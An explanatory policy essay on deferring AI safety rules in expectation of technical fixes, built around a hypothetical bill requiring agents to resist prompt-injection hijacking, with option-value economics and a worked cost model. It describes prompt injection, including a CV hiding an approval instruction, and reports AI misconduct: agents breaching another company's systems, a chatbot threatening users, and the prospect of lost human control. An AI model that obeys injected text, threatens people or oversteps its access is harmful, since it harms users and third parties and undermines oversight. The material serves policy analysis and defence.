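# Deferring AI safety rules on the expectation of future technical fixes

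## What it means to hold back a safety rule until a fix arrives

Lawmakers regulating AI must decide when a rule starts as well as what it requires. A binding safety requirement is a legal duty, with penalties, to meet a safety condition before or while developing or deploying an AI system. A deferral is a decision not to apply such a requirement yet. Lawmakers sometimes defer a requirement because they expect a technical fix, meaning a method, tool or standard that would remove the danger, reduce it to an accepted level, or make a rule against it workable.

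Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require every AI agent on the market to resist hijacking by outsiders. AI agents are AI systems that read email, browse websites, run code and buy things with little human supervision. Developers tell the legislature that a much better defence is two years away. The legislature can apply the requirement now or wait two years.

Most hijacking of this kind works by prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system follows instructions contained in text it was meant to treat as data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system obeys. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*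 (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models and hijacked every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least resistant, in a set-up that helped the attackers by showing them the whole conversation. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if the attempts were independent, about 140 would give an even chance of hijacking the most resistant model.

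### Four reasons for waiting

People who want the legislature to wait may mean that the fix will make the rule unnecessary, that it will make compliance cheaper, that nobody can properly write or test the rule until the fix exists, or that time will show whether the danger is real. The first three claims depend on a fix arriving, but the last depends only on learning about the harm and requires a different kind of evidence.

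Before concluding that a rule will become unnecessary, lawmakers would need to see a defence that closes the hole, not just one that lowers the attack rate in a laboratory, and some reason to think developers will install it without being told to. David C doubts that such a defence is coming for prompt injection. SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a website's database, has a cure because programmers can make the database treat whatever a visitor types only as data. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no enforceable boundary between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never be fully curable. SQL injection also suggests that developers may be slow to install a defence. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that relied on SQL had protected themselves.

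The same test applies to alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A support agent trained to close complaints quickly is badly aligned if it learns to close them unanswered. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. They add that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Anyone who expects alignment research to make a rule unnecessary should therefore be able to say what assurance would count and who would check it.

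The claim that compliance will become cheaper is more modest. Supporting it requires the cost of complying today, a credible estimate of the cost later, and an estimate of how much of today's spending would be sunk. A sunk cost is money or effort that can't be recovered if the decision is later reversed. For example, if a regulator builds a laboratory for a test that is obsolete in two years, the cost of fitting it out is sunk. Even strong evidence for the claim would justify only delaying a rule, not going without one. Delay can also hurt the industry. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, from the America First Policy Institute, reports that many organisations give the lack of strong security standards as a reason to postpone or abandon their use of agents. A voluntary standard might satisfy those buyers, though, so this is not quite an argument for a binding requirement.

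Whether lawmakers can write a safety rule yet depends on the rule. Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use. They also describe how rules can become outdated. Some governments decide which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them, but developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers. Resistance to hijacking, though, can already be compared across models. The competition ranked 13 models by one method, and robustness depended more on the model family and its training than on raw capability. That suggests a legislature could ask the weaker developers to come closer to what the best already achieve. It could also regulate the software around the model. David C recommends that an agent reading a stranger's email lose access to any tool the stranger would not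 be allowed to use, and an inspector could check for that today. A lawmaker who is told that a rule can't be written yet should therefore ask which measurement is missing, who is working on it, and why no cruder rule would do.

Waiting to learn whether a danger is real makes sense only if someone is collecting evidence of harm and the decision-makers have said in advance what finding would change their decision. This argument for waiting is weak for prompt injection, which security staff already see regularly. It is stronger when the danger is partly a forecast, as with biological weapons. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models might help novices make them, and researchers still find it hard to say how much material obstacles hold novices back.

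Keeping the four apart is useful in practice because advocates who conflate them can defend the deferral after any single disappointment. They can say the harm is unproven if the defence slips by a year, or that the defence is close if the harm appears.

### The forms a deferral takes, and who carries the risk

Deferrals differ mainly in what developers owe in the meantime and in who has to act to bring the waiting to an end.

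- The legislature can pass no law, or a governor can veto one, as Gavin Newsom did with California's SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models. Developers then owe nothing new, and the bill's supporters have to start again.
- Lawmakers can pass the requirement and set a later application date, or move an existing date back, as the European Union did in 2026 with parts of its AI Act. Firms know what is coming, and the rule starts unless somebody intervenes again.
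- A regulator can grant waivers from a rule that applies to everyone else, for instance for an agent that a hospital already depends on. Fewer people are exposed, but outsiders may find it hard to learn how many waivers there are.
- Governments can accept voluntary commitments in place of law. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and they describe most risk management as still voluntary. A company can rewrite its own framework.

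Officials also make case-by-case requests, which fall somewhere between a commitment and a rule. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. A request like this works quickly, but the next developer learns little from it about what the government will want from them.

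During any of these waits, the risk falls largely on people who had no part in the decision. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of non-consensual intimate imagery, so a developer's own losses are a poor guide to the total harm. Suing afterwards may not put this right, because a failure can involve the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user, and it is unclear how courts will divide the responsibility.

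Criminal law has a gap here too. The main US computer-crime statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* explains that the statute fits a hijacked agent badly because the attacker who plants the text never accesses the system directly, while the agent does have access but cannot have the required intent. California nonetheless sued OpenAI in November 2026. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, reports 80 loss-of-control incidents behind the suit. They include a July breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Such a lawsuit can punish and perhaps compensate, but only after the breach has happened.

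### The case for waiting

Bengio and colleagues call this general problem the "evidence dilemma". The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years and evidence about new risks and ways to reduce them arrives slowly. Lawmakers may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend one over the other.

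Those who favour waiting worry first that bad rules will become entrenched. A rule that lawmakers write before they understand a problem can aim at the wrong thing, and it is hard to repeal once firms have organised themselves around it and an agency has staff to enforce it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) opposes this view but quotes several people who hold some version of it. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask that a risk meet a high evidentiary standard before it justifies "highly committal policy", which still leaves room for less committal policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that no past data exist to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level AI.

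A legislature that waits keeps what economists call a real option, which is the right, without the obligation, to take a costly decision later, when more is known. For example, a city that buys the strip of land beside a road can widen the road in ten years, or never. Regulators have a similar option because they can defer a decision as well as act or refuse, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* notes.

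Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, treat regulation as an investment that carries options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They still think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the possible harm is so large. On their account, a rule that lawmakers can easily amend also keeps choices open. The argument for waiting is strongest when a rule is both expensive to set up and hard to undo.

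### The case for acting

Harm may occur before the fix arrives, and some of it may be irreversible, meaning that no later rule, repair or payment can undo it. If a hijacked agent publishes a patient's medical records, for example, no court can make the people who read them forget what they read. Releasing a model can also be irreversible. Anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and developers cannot recall those copies, so a rule that starts in two years may never affect copies downloaded before then.

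Casper and colleagues also object to waiting for evidence, which they do not expect to appear on its own because the people best placed to produce it have reasons not to. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down the dangers they notice, since an opposing lawyer may later find the document. Even a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The Challenger space shuttle had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

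They also argue from history, printing three calls for more evidence without naming the speakers and inviting the reader to guess who said what. One comes from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter against SB 1047. The likeness is striking, but it shows only that interested parties have abused the argument before. That is a good reason to ask who is making it now (five of Bommasani's group, they say, had industry ties that the article did not disclose), but it doesn't establish that the evidence on a particular AI risk is good enough to act on.

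Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place, while the United Kingdom and the United States each had one, a government AI institute. Several jurisdictions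 have since added transparency and incident-reporting rules.

The paper answers two objections. The first is that the duties are burdensome, and the paper replies that the largest developers have already publicly promised to do the heaviest of them. That is less reassuring for a smaller firm, and the paper offers no cost figures. The second objection is that paperwork requirements will eventually lead to bans. The paper accepts that this could happen, but argues that it would happen because the information had persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be shielded from information about the products it uses.

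The hijacking bill can be split in the same way. Keeping agents off the market until they resist attack is a substantive requirement, and a legislature with good evidence about the coming defence might reasonably postpone it. But the promised defence is no reason to delay duties to test agents for hijacking, publish the results and report incidents. Without two years of such results, the legislature would have little basis for judging the defence when it arrived.

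## Calculating whether waiting is worth it

A legislature told to wait for a better defence against hijacking can calculate what waiting is worth. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much a planner gains by keeping a decision open until information or a fix arrives. They call this gain the option value of waiting, or quasi-option value in environmental economics.

### The argument in its original form

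Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how planners should judge a project whose environmental costs are still uncertain. Analysts usually replaced the uncertain cost with its average and treated that figure as certain. Claude Henry analysed the same problem in a separate paper that year and called his result the "irreversibility effect".

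Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice over two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land or preserve it, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns what each use is worth. A planner who developed the land in the first period cannot reverse that choice, but one who waited can pick the better use. For the planner who waited, the second period is worth E[max(develop, preserve)], the average of the better outcomes. A planner who ignores the coming information would count only max(E[develop], E[preserve]), the better of the two averages, as Fisher admits to having done himself. The first figure is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the quasi-option value.

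The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest forever is worth 320 in total if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting one period and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140 either way. If the forest turns out not to hold valuable genetic information, a planner who only waited can clear it and get 140, instead of the 60 they would get if they had promised to preserve it forever.

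In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to firms. The EA Forum's *Option value*, an encyclopaedia entry on an effective altruism site, repeats their best-known example. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with even odds. At 10% interest, the average revenue is worth $2,200 today, so building now brings an average profit of $600. If the firm waits a year, it loses the first sale but builds only if the price rises. That plan is worth $773 today, so the firm should be willing to pay up to $173 for the right to delay.

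Arrow and Fisher found that an efficient policy would generally restrict an activity with uncertain environmental costs, a conclusion that people who use their argument against regulation tend to leave out. They favored postponing the risky project, since restricting it kept the choice open. Anyone who uses the argument against a safety rule has to show that the rule is harder to undo than the harm it would prevent, and with AI both can be hard to undo.

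As Fisher explains, the right to postpone is also valuable only to someone who learns in the meantime and can still act on what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms should adopt AI, cites a similar warning from Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision left to make. A legislative majority that drops the hijacking bill, collects no data and loses power before the two years are up has no such option.

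Acting at once may be better even when waiting would teach the decision-maker something useful. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows this with a project that costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with even odds. Starting now is worth 1 on average. Someone who waits can skip the project if it is going to fail, which makes waiting worth 1.5 on average, but a period later. Waiting is therefore better only if the decision-maker values a unit of benefit next period at more than two-thirds of a unit today.

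Economists have seldom measured how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter reports that in a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. It mattered far more in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, where the chance to learn for another year was worth over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvements, though only 158 people took part. It would be unwise to assume that the option value of an AI rule is large without calculating it.

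### The use of the argument against AI bills

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the option argument to AI legislation. Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responds to the worry that government is too slow to keep up with AI. He argues that a widening gap between the two is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise. Regulators hold a "regulatory real option", he writes, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. He adds the value of preserved flexibility to a regulation's immediate net benefits. Strictly, a new rule uses up some of that flexibility, so the loss should be subtracted from those benefits, as Dixit and Pindyck do for a firm that invests.

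In *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (2025), Rinehart applies the argument to two state bills. The Texas bill, known as TRAIGA, would have created an AI council with power to issue binding rules. It would also have required developers and the businesses using their systems to write reports and update them after every substantial modification, which could happen almost monthly for a leading language model. Rinehart makes similar complaints about Virginia's HB 2094 and its vague terms. He would rather states fill gaps in their existing laws, as the Massachusetts attorney general did by announcing that consumer protection law covers AI.

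Existing law matters to Rinehart's case because it limits the harm during the wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and points to court cases and settlements over biased algorithms. These are good evidence that a state can wait before writing a new discrimination law, but much weaker evidence about hijacked agents, which the main US computer-crime statute fits badly. Rinehart also concedes that businesses experience the regulator's option to wait as uncertainty about the rules, and some would pay to be rid of it.

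The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes the same argument and offers a precedent. In 2004 the US Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety rules for commercial human spaceflight for several years, unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to disclose their vehicles' safety records and get passengers' written consent. The agency continued to license launches, investigate accidents and protect the general public. ICLE credits the policy with helping build a thriving industry and giving the regulator enough flight data to write better rules.

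The spaceflight law is a good example of a deferral that produced information, but its approach doesn't transfer easily to AI agents. Passengers knowingly accepted the risk, whereas a patient whose records leak through a hospital's hijacked agent never agreed to it and may never learn that the agent was involved. Congress also kept the protections for people on the ground, who are the closest equivalent to that patient.

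### A two-period model

The option argument can be turned into a test for the hijacking bill. Suppose the legislature can impose the requirement now or defer it for one period while waiting for the fix. Suppose also that the rule works fully while it is in force, and that the legislature lifts it if the fix arrives. Whether deferring is worthwhile then depends on six quantities.

- K is the sunk cost of setting up the rule, such as the regulator's test laboratory and the developers' redesign work.
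- C is the cost of the rule in each period, including testing, paperwork and useful products that reach the market late.
- H is the harm in each period without the rule. It includes harm that nobody can reverse, such as leaked medical records.
- p is the chance that the fix arrives during the deferral.
- L is the chance that, if the fix has not arrived, it is by then too late to impose the rule. For example, hospitals and banks might depend so heavily on weakly defended agents that no government could withdraw them.
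- D is the loss in that case.

If the legislature acts now, it incurs K and C in the first period. It incurs C again in the second period only if the fix has not arrived, which has probability 1 − p.

Cost of acting now = K + C + (1 − p)C

If the legislature defers, the public bears H in the first period. If the fix then arrives, there are no further losses. If it doesn't, the legislature either imposes the rule late, at a cost of K + C, or is too late to act, and the public loses D.

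Cost of deferring = H + (1 − p)[(1 − L)(K + C) + L·D]

The square bracket is equal to K + C + L(D − K − C). Subtracting (1 − p)(K + C) from both costs leaves a shorter comparison. Deferral wins when

H + (1 − p)L(D − K − C) < C + pK

The right-hand side is what the legislature saves by waiting. It saves C because the rule does not run in the first period. With probability p, the fix arrives and makes the set-up unnecessary, which also saves K. The left-hand side is the loss from waiting. The public suffers H in the first period, and the fix may fail and the rule may come too late, in which case the loss is D instead of the K + C that a delayed rule would have cost.

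Only one of the savings, pK, depends on the fix. If H is smaller than C and there is no risk of being too late, deferring is better even when the fix has no chance of arriving. The legislature should then ask whether it wants the rule at all, since the rule's running cost is greater than the harm it prevents. If H is larger than C + K, the legislature should act now even if the fix is certain to arrive on time.

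As an illustration, suppose K = 10, C = 4, H = 6 and p = 0.7, though nobody has measured these values for a real bill. Acting now costs 10 + 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 15.2. If the legislature can always impose the rule later (L = 0), deferring costs 6 + 0.3 × 14 = 10.2, so waiting is clearly better.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the legislature acts too late, with a loss of 300, while the likelihood of the fix and the cost of the rule stay the same. The expected loss from deferring is then 6 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 300) = 18.78, so acting now is better.

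| Chance of being too late (L) | Loss if too late (D) | Cost of acting now | Cost of deferring | Chance of the fix needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 15.2 | 10.2 | 20% |
| 10% | 300 | 15.2 | 18.78 | 79% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 15.2 | 99.78 | 97% |

The last column comes from solving the test for p. If X stands for L(D − K − C), waiting is justified when p is greater than (H − C + X)/(K + X). Gibson and Tang consider this kind of break-even analysis for AI rules because ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly with such uncertain figures. A legislature may have no idea whether the chance of a fix is 60% or 75%, but it can still decide whether to wait when the break-even figure is 20% or 97%, whereas it needs a more precise estimate when the figure is 79%.

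The legislature can also fix p at 70% and calculate the largest risk of being too late that it could accept. This limit is about 5.8% if the loss is 300 and about 0.56% if the loss is 3,000. An adviser who favours waiting should be able to explain why the actual risk is below the limit.

If the fix fails, the legislature pays 14 to impose the rule late, although the rule prevents only 6 of ordinary harm in the second period. That makes sense only if many more periods follow, because the rule saves a net 2 per period and needs more than five periods to recover its set-up cost. If it will not last that long, and there is no larger loss to prevent, the legislature would do better without it. Adding later periods does not otherwise change the test, because a rule that is still needed costs the same from then on whether it started early or late. However, D has to cover the whole future, minus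 whatever the rule would have cost to run.

Rinehart's case against the Texas bill is mostly about K, C and H. A new council raises K, reports that need constant updating raise C, and existing law keeps H low, all of which favour waiting. He doesn't estimate L or D, which are enough to reverse the answer in the example.

### What the model leaves out

Discounting favours waiting, because people usually give less weight to a cost next year than to the same cost today, and deferral moves costs into the future. It had the opposite effect in Traeger's example, where waiting postponed a benefit. At ordinary interest rates, discounting makes only a modest difference. When L is 10% and D is 300, waiting becomes the better choice only if the legislature counts second-period costs at less than about 69% of their face value.

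The calculation also overstates the case for the rule by assuming that it works fully. If the rule prevents only half of the ordinary harm and removes only half of the risk of being too late, the loss is about 23.5 from acting now and about 19.6 from deferring, so waiting is better. The rule has to be about 76% effective before acting becomes the better choice in this example. This is a serious problem for the hijacking bill, because nobody yet knows how to make an agent fully resistant. A legislature should therefore ask for evidence both that the rule works and that the fix is coming.

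The case for waiting is also stronger if a rule stays in force after it is no longer needed. In the model, the legislature lifts the requirement as soon as the fix arrives, but an agency may defend its rule, and firms that have already paid to comply may want their competitors to pay too. Each extra period adds p × C, or 2.8, to the expected cost of acting now. With D at 300, one extra period makes acting only slightly better than deferring, and two make deferring better. Expiry dates and mandatory reviews, which ICLE recommends for AI regulations, would reduce this cost, so a legislature that can commit to repealing a rule has less reason to delay it.

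The prospect of a partial fix usually strengthens the case for acting now. A new defence might halve the number of successful hijackings and still leave enough of them to justify the rule. The legislature would then have to pay the set-up cost anyway, after tolerating the harm in the meantime. So p should be the chance of a fix good enough to let the legislature lift the rule, which may be much lower than the chance of some improvement. If half of the hoped-for fixes would fall short, p drops from 70% to 35%. That is still high enough to justify waiting when the legislature can always act later, but far below the 79% needed when it might be too late.

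Sometimes a fix makes a rule cheaper to follow without making it unnecessary. If developers who complied early can switch to the cheaper method as easily as everyone else, acting now and waiting benefit equally from the lower running costs. The fix favors waiting only if it also reduces the set-up cost for those who start late.

Finally, the model treats p as the same whether or not the legislature acts. But a rule may speed up the fix by giving developers a reason to work on it, or slow it down by diverting their engineers to paperwork.

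### Whether detection can replace prevention

Rinehart gives half a sentence to the largest possible losses, writing that for people worried about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), "detection is more important than prevention". He doesn't argue for this, though he does say that the federal government, rather than the states, should handle speculative risks.

The remark has a reasonable basis, since a government that doesn't know which danger is coming may aim a preventive rule at the wrong one, while a good monitoring system could detect several. But in the model, detection lowers the loss, L, only if the monitors notice the danger and the warning leaves somebody enough time to respond.

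Suppose that without monitoring there is a 10% chance of being too late. If monitors spot the danger in 90% of these cases, and half of their warnings leave time to act, monitoring averts 45% of the cases and lowers L to 5.5%. If D is 300, that is just below the limit of 5.8%, so waiting for the fix becomes the better choice.

With a loss of 3,000, however, the limit is 0.56%. Even if monitors never missed anything, about 94% of their warnings would have to leave time to respond. Detection must be closer to perfect as the loss grows, so Rinehart's remark is least convincing for the existential risks he had in mind. Time to respond is also scarce, because legislation is slow and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

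Detection may depend on a binding requirement. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for such models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) values such duties because they keep regulators informed, but warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law is unclear about which incidents this one covers. It wants the law read more broadly and with more weight on its purpose, and it wants stronger incentives for voluntary reports. Anyone who prefers detection to prevention therefore has a reason to support a clear reporting duty now, even if they oppose other rules.

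*Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Winter and Bullock from the same institute, argues that governments should prepare in order to keep their options open. Winter and Bullock want to avoid over-regulation in the short term but expect governments will eventually have to govern very powerful AI. Because competent institutions take a long time to build, a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may not be ready in time. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, legal definitions that regulators can update quickly, and the capacity to test models before release.

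Preparation of this kind lowers L directly. If it reduced the chance of being too late from 10% to 2%, with D at 300, deferring would cost about 11.9 instead of 18.78. The legislature could then spend up to 3.3 on preparing and still do better than by imposing the full rule now. Winter and Bullock say that the burden on AI companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear the cost. That is plausible for whistleblower protection and government expertise, but less obvious for mandatory testing, which they also want governments to prepare for. A legislature should include whatever testing costs developers in the cost of waiting.

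## Working out which losses can be reversed

The hijacking example depended heavily on L, the chance that the legislature acts too late, and D, the loss in that case. L, D and K, the sunk cost of setting up the rule, all depend on what people can undo. Economists who study climate change have spent decades weighing permanent harm against money that nobody can get back.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

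Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversible loss that have opposite effects on when to adopt an environmental policy. The first is money spent on prevention. A coal-burning power company that installs scrubbers to clean its smoke can't recover the money if acid rain turns out to do little damage. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores the value of waiting to learn more, which biases it toward adopting such policies. The second is environmental damage, since greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time and a cleared forest may never grow back. Ordinary analysis also ignores the advantage of preventing irreversible harm, which biases it against adopting a policy.

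Irreversibility matters only when there is uncertainty, because a planner who knew every future cost and benefit would choose correctly at the start and never want to go back. For everyone else, it matters which surprise would leave them stuck with an earlier choice. If a pollutant lingers, the risk is that it proves more harmful than expected, since a tighter limit doesn't remove what is already in the air. If it clears quickly but the control equipment lasts for decades, the risk is that the pollutant proves less harmful, and companies have already bought equipment that nobody needed.

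If the legislature delays the hijacking bill, it might discover that agents are more dangerous than it thought after hospitals have come to rely on them. If it passes the bill, a cheap defence might appear just after developers have redesigned their products to comply.

### When the prospect of learning favours waiting

Economists have found that expecting to learn more about a permanent harm justifies more care in the meantime only in some circumstances. Arrow and Fisher's earlier work seems to imply that it always does.

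According to Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996), a society that expects to learn may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the investment is wasted. Pindyck writes that the balance in Kolstad's two-period model depends on how fast the gases decay compared with how fast the equipment wears out, and on the expected benefit of cutting emissions. In another paper that year, Kolstad added learning to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. Learning favoured weaker early cuts in that model because only the sunk investment mattered. Warming was slow enough that governments could always correct course by emitting slightly less later.

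The economist Epstein had proved, under certain conditions, whether the prospect of learning more calls for stricter or looser policy now. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails those conditions, and they derived a condition of their own. In a working-paper version, they also adapted an existing warming model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information justified smaller emissions cuts now.

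In *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, Webster (2000) explains the condition behind both results. The permanence of past emissions constrains people only if they would want to remove carbon from the air once they learn the truth. If bad news would only lead them to emit less from then on, they have lost no option that they would have used. Pindyck adds the qualification that cuts often become disproportionately expensive as they get larger, so a modest cut today can be worthwhile if it avoids a much larger one later. An AI rule that developers have to meet in a hurry may similarly cost more than K.

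*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) makes a stronger case for waiting. In one example, a policy permanently ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Without uncertainty, the policy is worth adopting once each ton in the environment does $16 of damage a year. Uncertainty about future damage doubles that threshold to $32, so a planner who sees damage of $20 should wait, even though ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting. With twice as much uncertainty, the threshold is almost $60. The threshold rises because adopting the policy commits society to the whole future path of cuts, while waiting briefly adds only a little more pollution. The result assumes that all of the policy's costs are sunk, which Pindyck concedes may be extreme.

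None of these results allows for catastrophe. In his later review, Pindyck reports that models with catastrophes can favour earlier and stricter cuts, but only if the chance of catastrophe depends strongly on the amount of pollution. He describes a 1994 model by Clarke and Reed in which a catastrophe that is equally likely whatever people do is a reason to pollute more, since polluting less would not reduce the risk. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2013), in *The Social Cost of Stochastic and Irreversible Climate Change*, found that models with uncertainty, including about climate tipping events, imply much higher carbon taxes than models without it.

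The equivalent question for AI is whether the rule would make a catastrophe less likely. Winter and Bullock are unsure that restrictions in liberal democracies would reduce the risk, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. A legislature that shares their doubt should count only the part of the risk that its rule could remove.

Economists also disagree about how often learning favours delay. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" (roughly, their tendency to save more when their future income becomes riskier) is more than twice their aversion to risk. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that early caution can be right even when this condition fails, and that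 the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *Learning and climate change*, an overview of newer research, reports a clear consensus that the prospect of learning does not support postponing emission cuts. This is compatible with Kolstad's and Ulph and Ulph's results, which favour smaller cuts now rather than none.

Webster offers the most useful test for legislators. Expected learning should change today's decision only if today's action changes the marginal costs or damages that people will face when they decide again. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are emissions in two periods and C₂ is the total cost in the second. Whether people learn in between makes no difference to the best x₁ when

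∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0

Today's emissions may still add to tomorrow's damage, but they don't change which choice will be best tomorrow. When today's decision does affect tomorrow's best choice, the prospect of learning more can favour either more or less restriction today. The hijacking bill involves effects in both directions. If hospitals build an agent into their work this year, a rule will be harder to impose next year, but it will be easier to impose if the regulator builds a laboratory this year.

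### Four questions about an AI loss

A legislature can look for such links by asking four questions about each harm that might occur during a deferral:

- Can anyone recall the system?
- Can anyone repair the damage?
- Can users stop depending on the system?
- Would those who gained from the delay block the rule later?

Ross and Woodward (2022), in *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation*, call a causal relation irreversible if restoring the cause to its original state does not restore the effect. If heavy smoking causes lung cancer, for example, quitting will not cure it. Similarly, a developer may be able to switch off an AI system within minutes but not to undo what it has done.

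| Loss | Recall | Repair | Dependence | Later opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | No | Depends on the misuse | Users can often switch models | Likely from firms that build on them |
| Stolen weights | No | Depends on the thief | Little lawful use to unwind | Unlikely |
| Agent withdrawn from service | Yes | Partly | Depends on whether staff or older systems remain | Possible from customers |
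| Biased hiring tool | Yes | Partly, if records exist | Employers can usually switch back | Possible from vendors and employers |
| Loss of human control over AI | No | Probably not | Probably not | Opposition may no longer matter |

A later rule can't reach copies of published weights, a model's trained parameters, but it can still cover the next model. Setting L at 100% for the whole bill would therefore be a mistake. The legislature is too late only for the models already published, and D should cover the harm those models could do over their useful lives.

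Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, and the theft may go unnoticed because the developer still has its own copy. But a theft creates few lawful users who would resist a security rule later. The main danger in deferring such a rule is that a theft happens first. The legislature can estimate the chance of a theft from security tests and past intrusions, without forecasting hospital staffing or lobbying.

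A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once, but withdrawal alone doesn't undo earlier losses. A bank may be able to reverse a payment that a hijacked agent made, but a hospital can't take back leaked medical records. Withdrawing the agent is also harder if the hospital no longer has the staff to do the agent's work, because patients would suffer.

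Suppose an employer finds that its hiring tool has been unfairly rejecting older applicants. It can stop using the tool, reconsider the applications and compensate the people it turned away. The last two steps depend on having the applications and scores, so an inexpensive duty to keep them during the deferral would make more of the harm repairable. Compensation can replace lost pay but not a missed career. Existing discrimination law also gives applicants some protection. Waiting is easier to defend for this loss than for the other four.

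Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down. The answers about reversibility are bad almost by definition, so they help in judging how serious the loss would be, but not how likely it is. In this case, L is the chance that control is lost during the deferral when the rule would have prevented it, and the legislature needs separate evidence to estimate L.

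### The same questions about the rule

Rules can also cause permanent losses. Winter and Bullock write that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because cheap nuclear energy could have prevented deaths from air pollution. Whether or not that estimate is right, any deaths that a safety rule causes are irreversible too. If the hijacking bill delayed an agent that helps doctors catch dangerous drug interactions, some patients would suffer permanent harm, and that harm belongs in C.

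K should include only spending that can't be recovered. That may include a test designed around an old attack, but not a secure data centre, which remains useful after a fix arrives. If half the set-up spending in the worked example would still be useful after the fix, K falls from 10 to 5. With a loss of 300, the largest acceptable risk of being too late then falls from 5.8% to about 1.7%. An industry group that presents its whole compliance budget as a sunk cost can therefore make waiting look much safer than it is.

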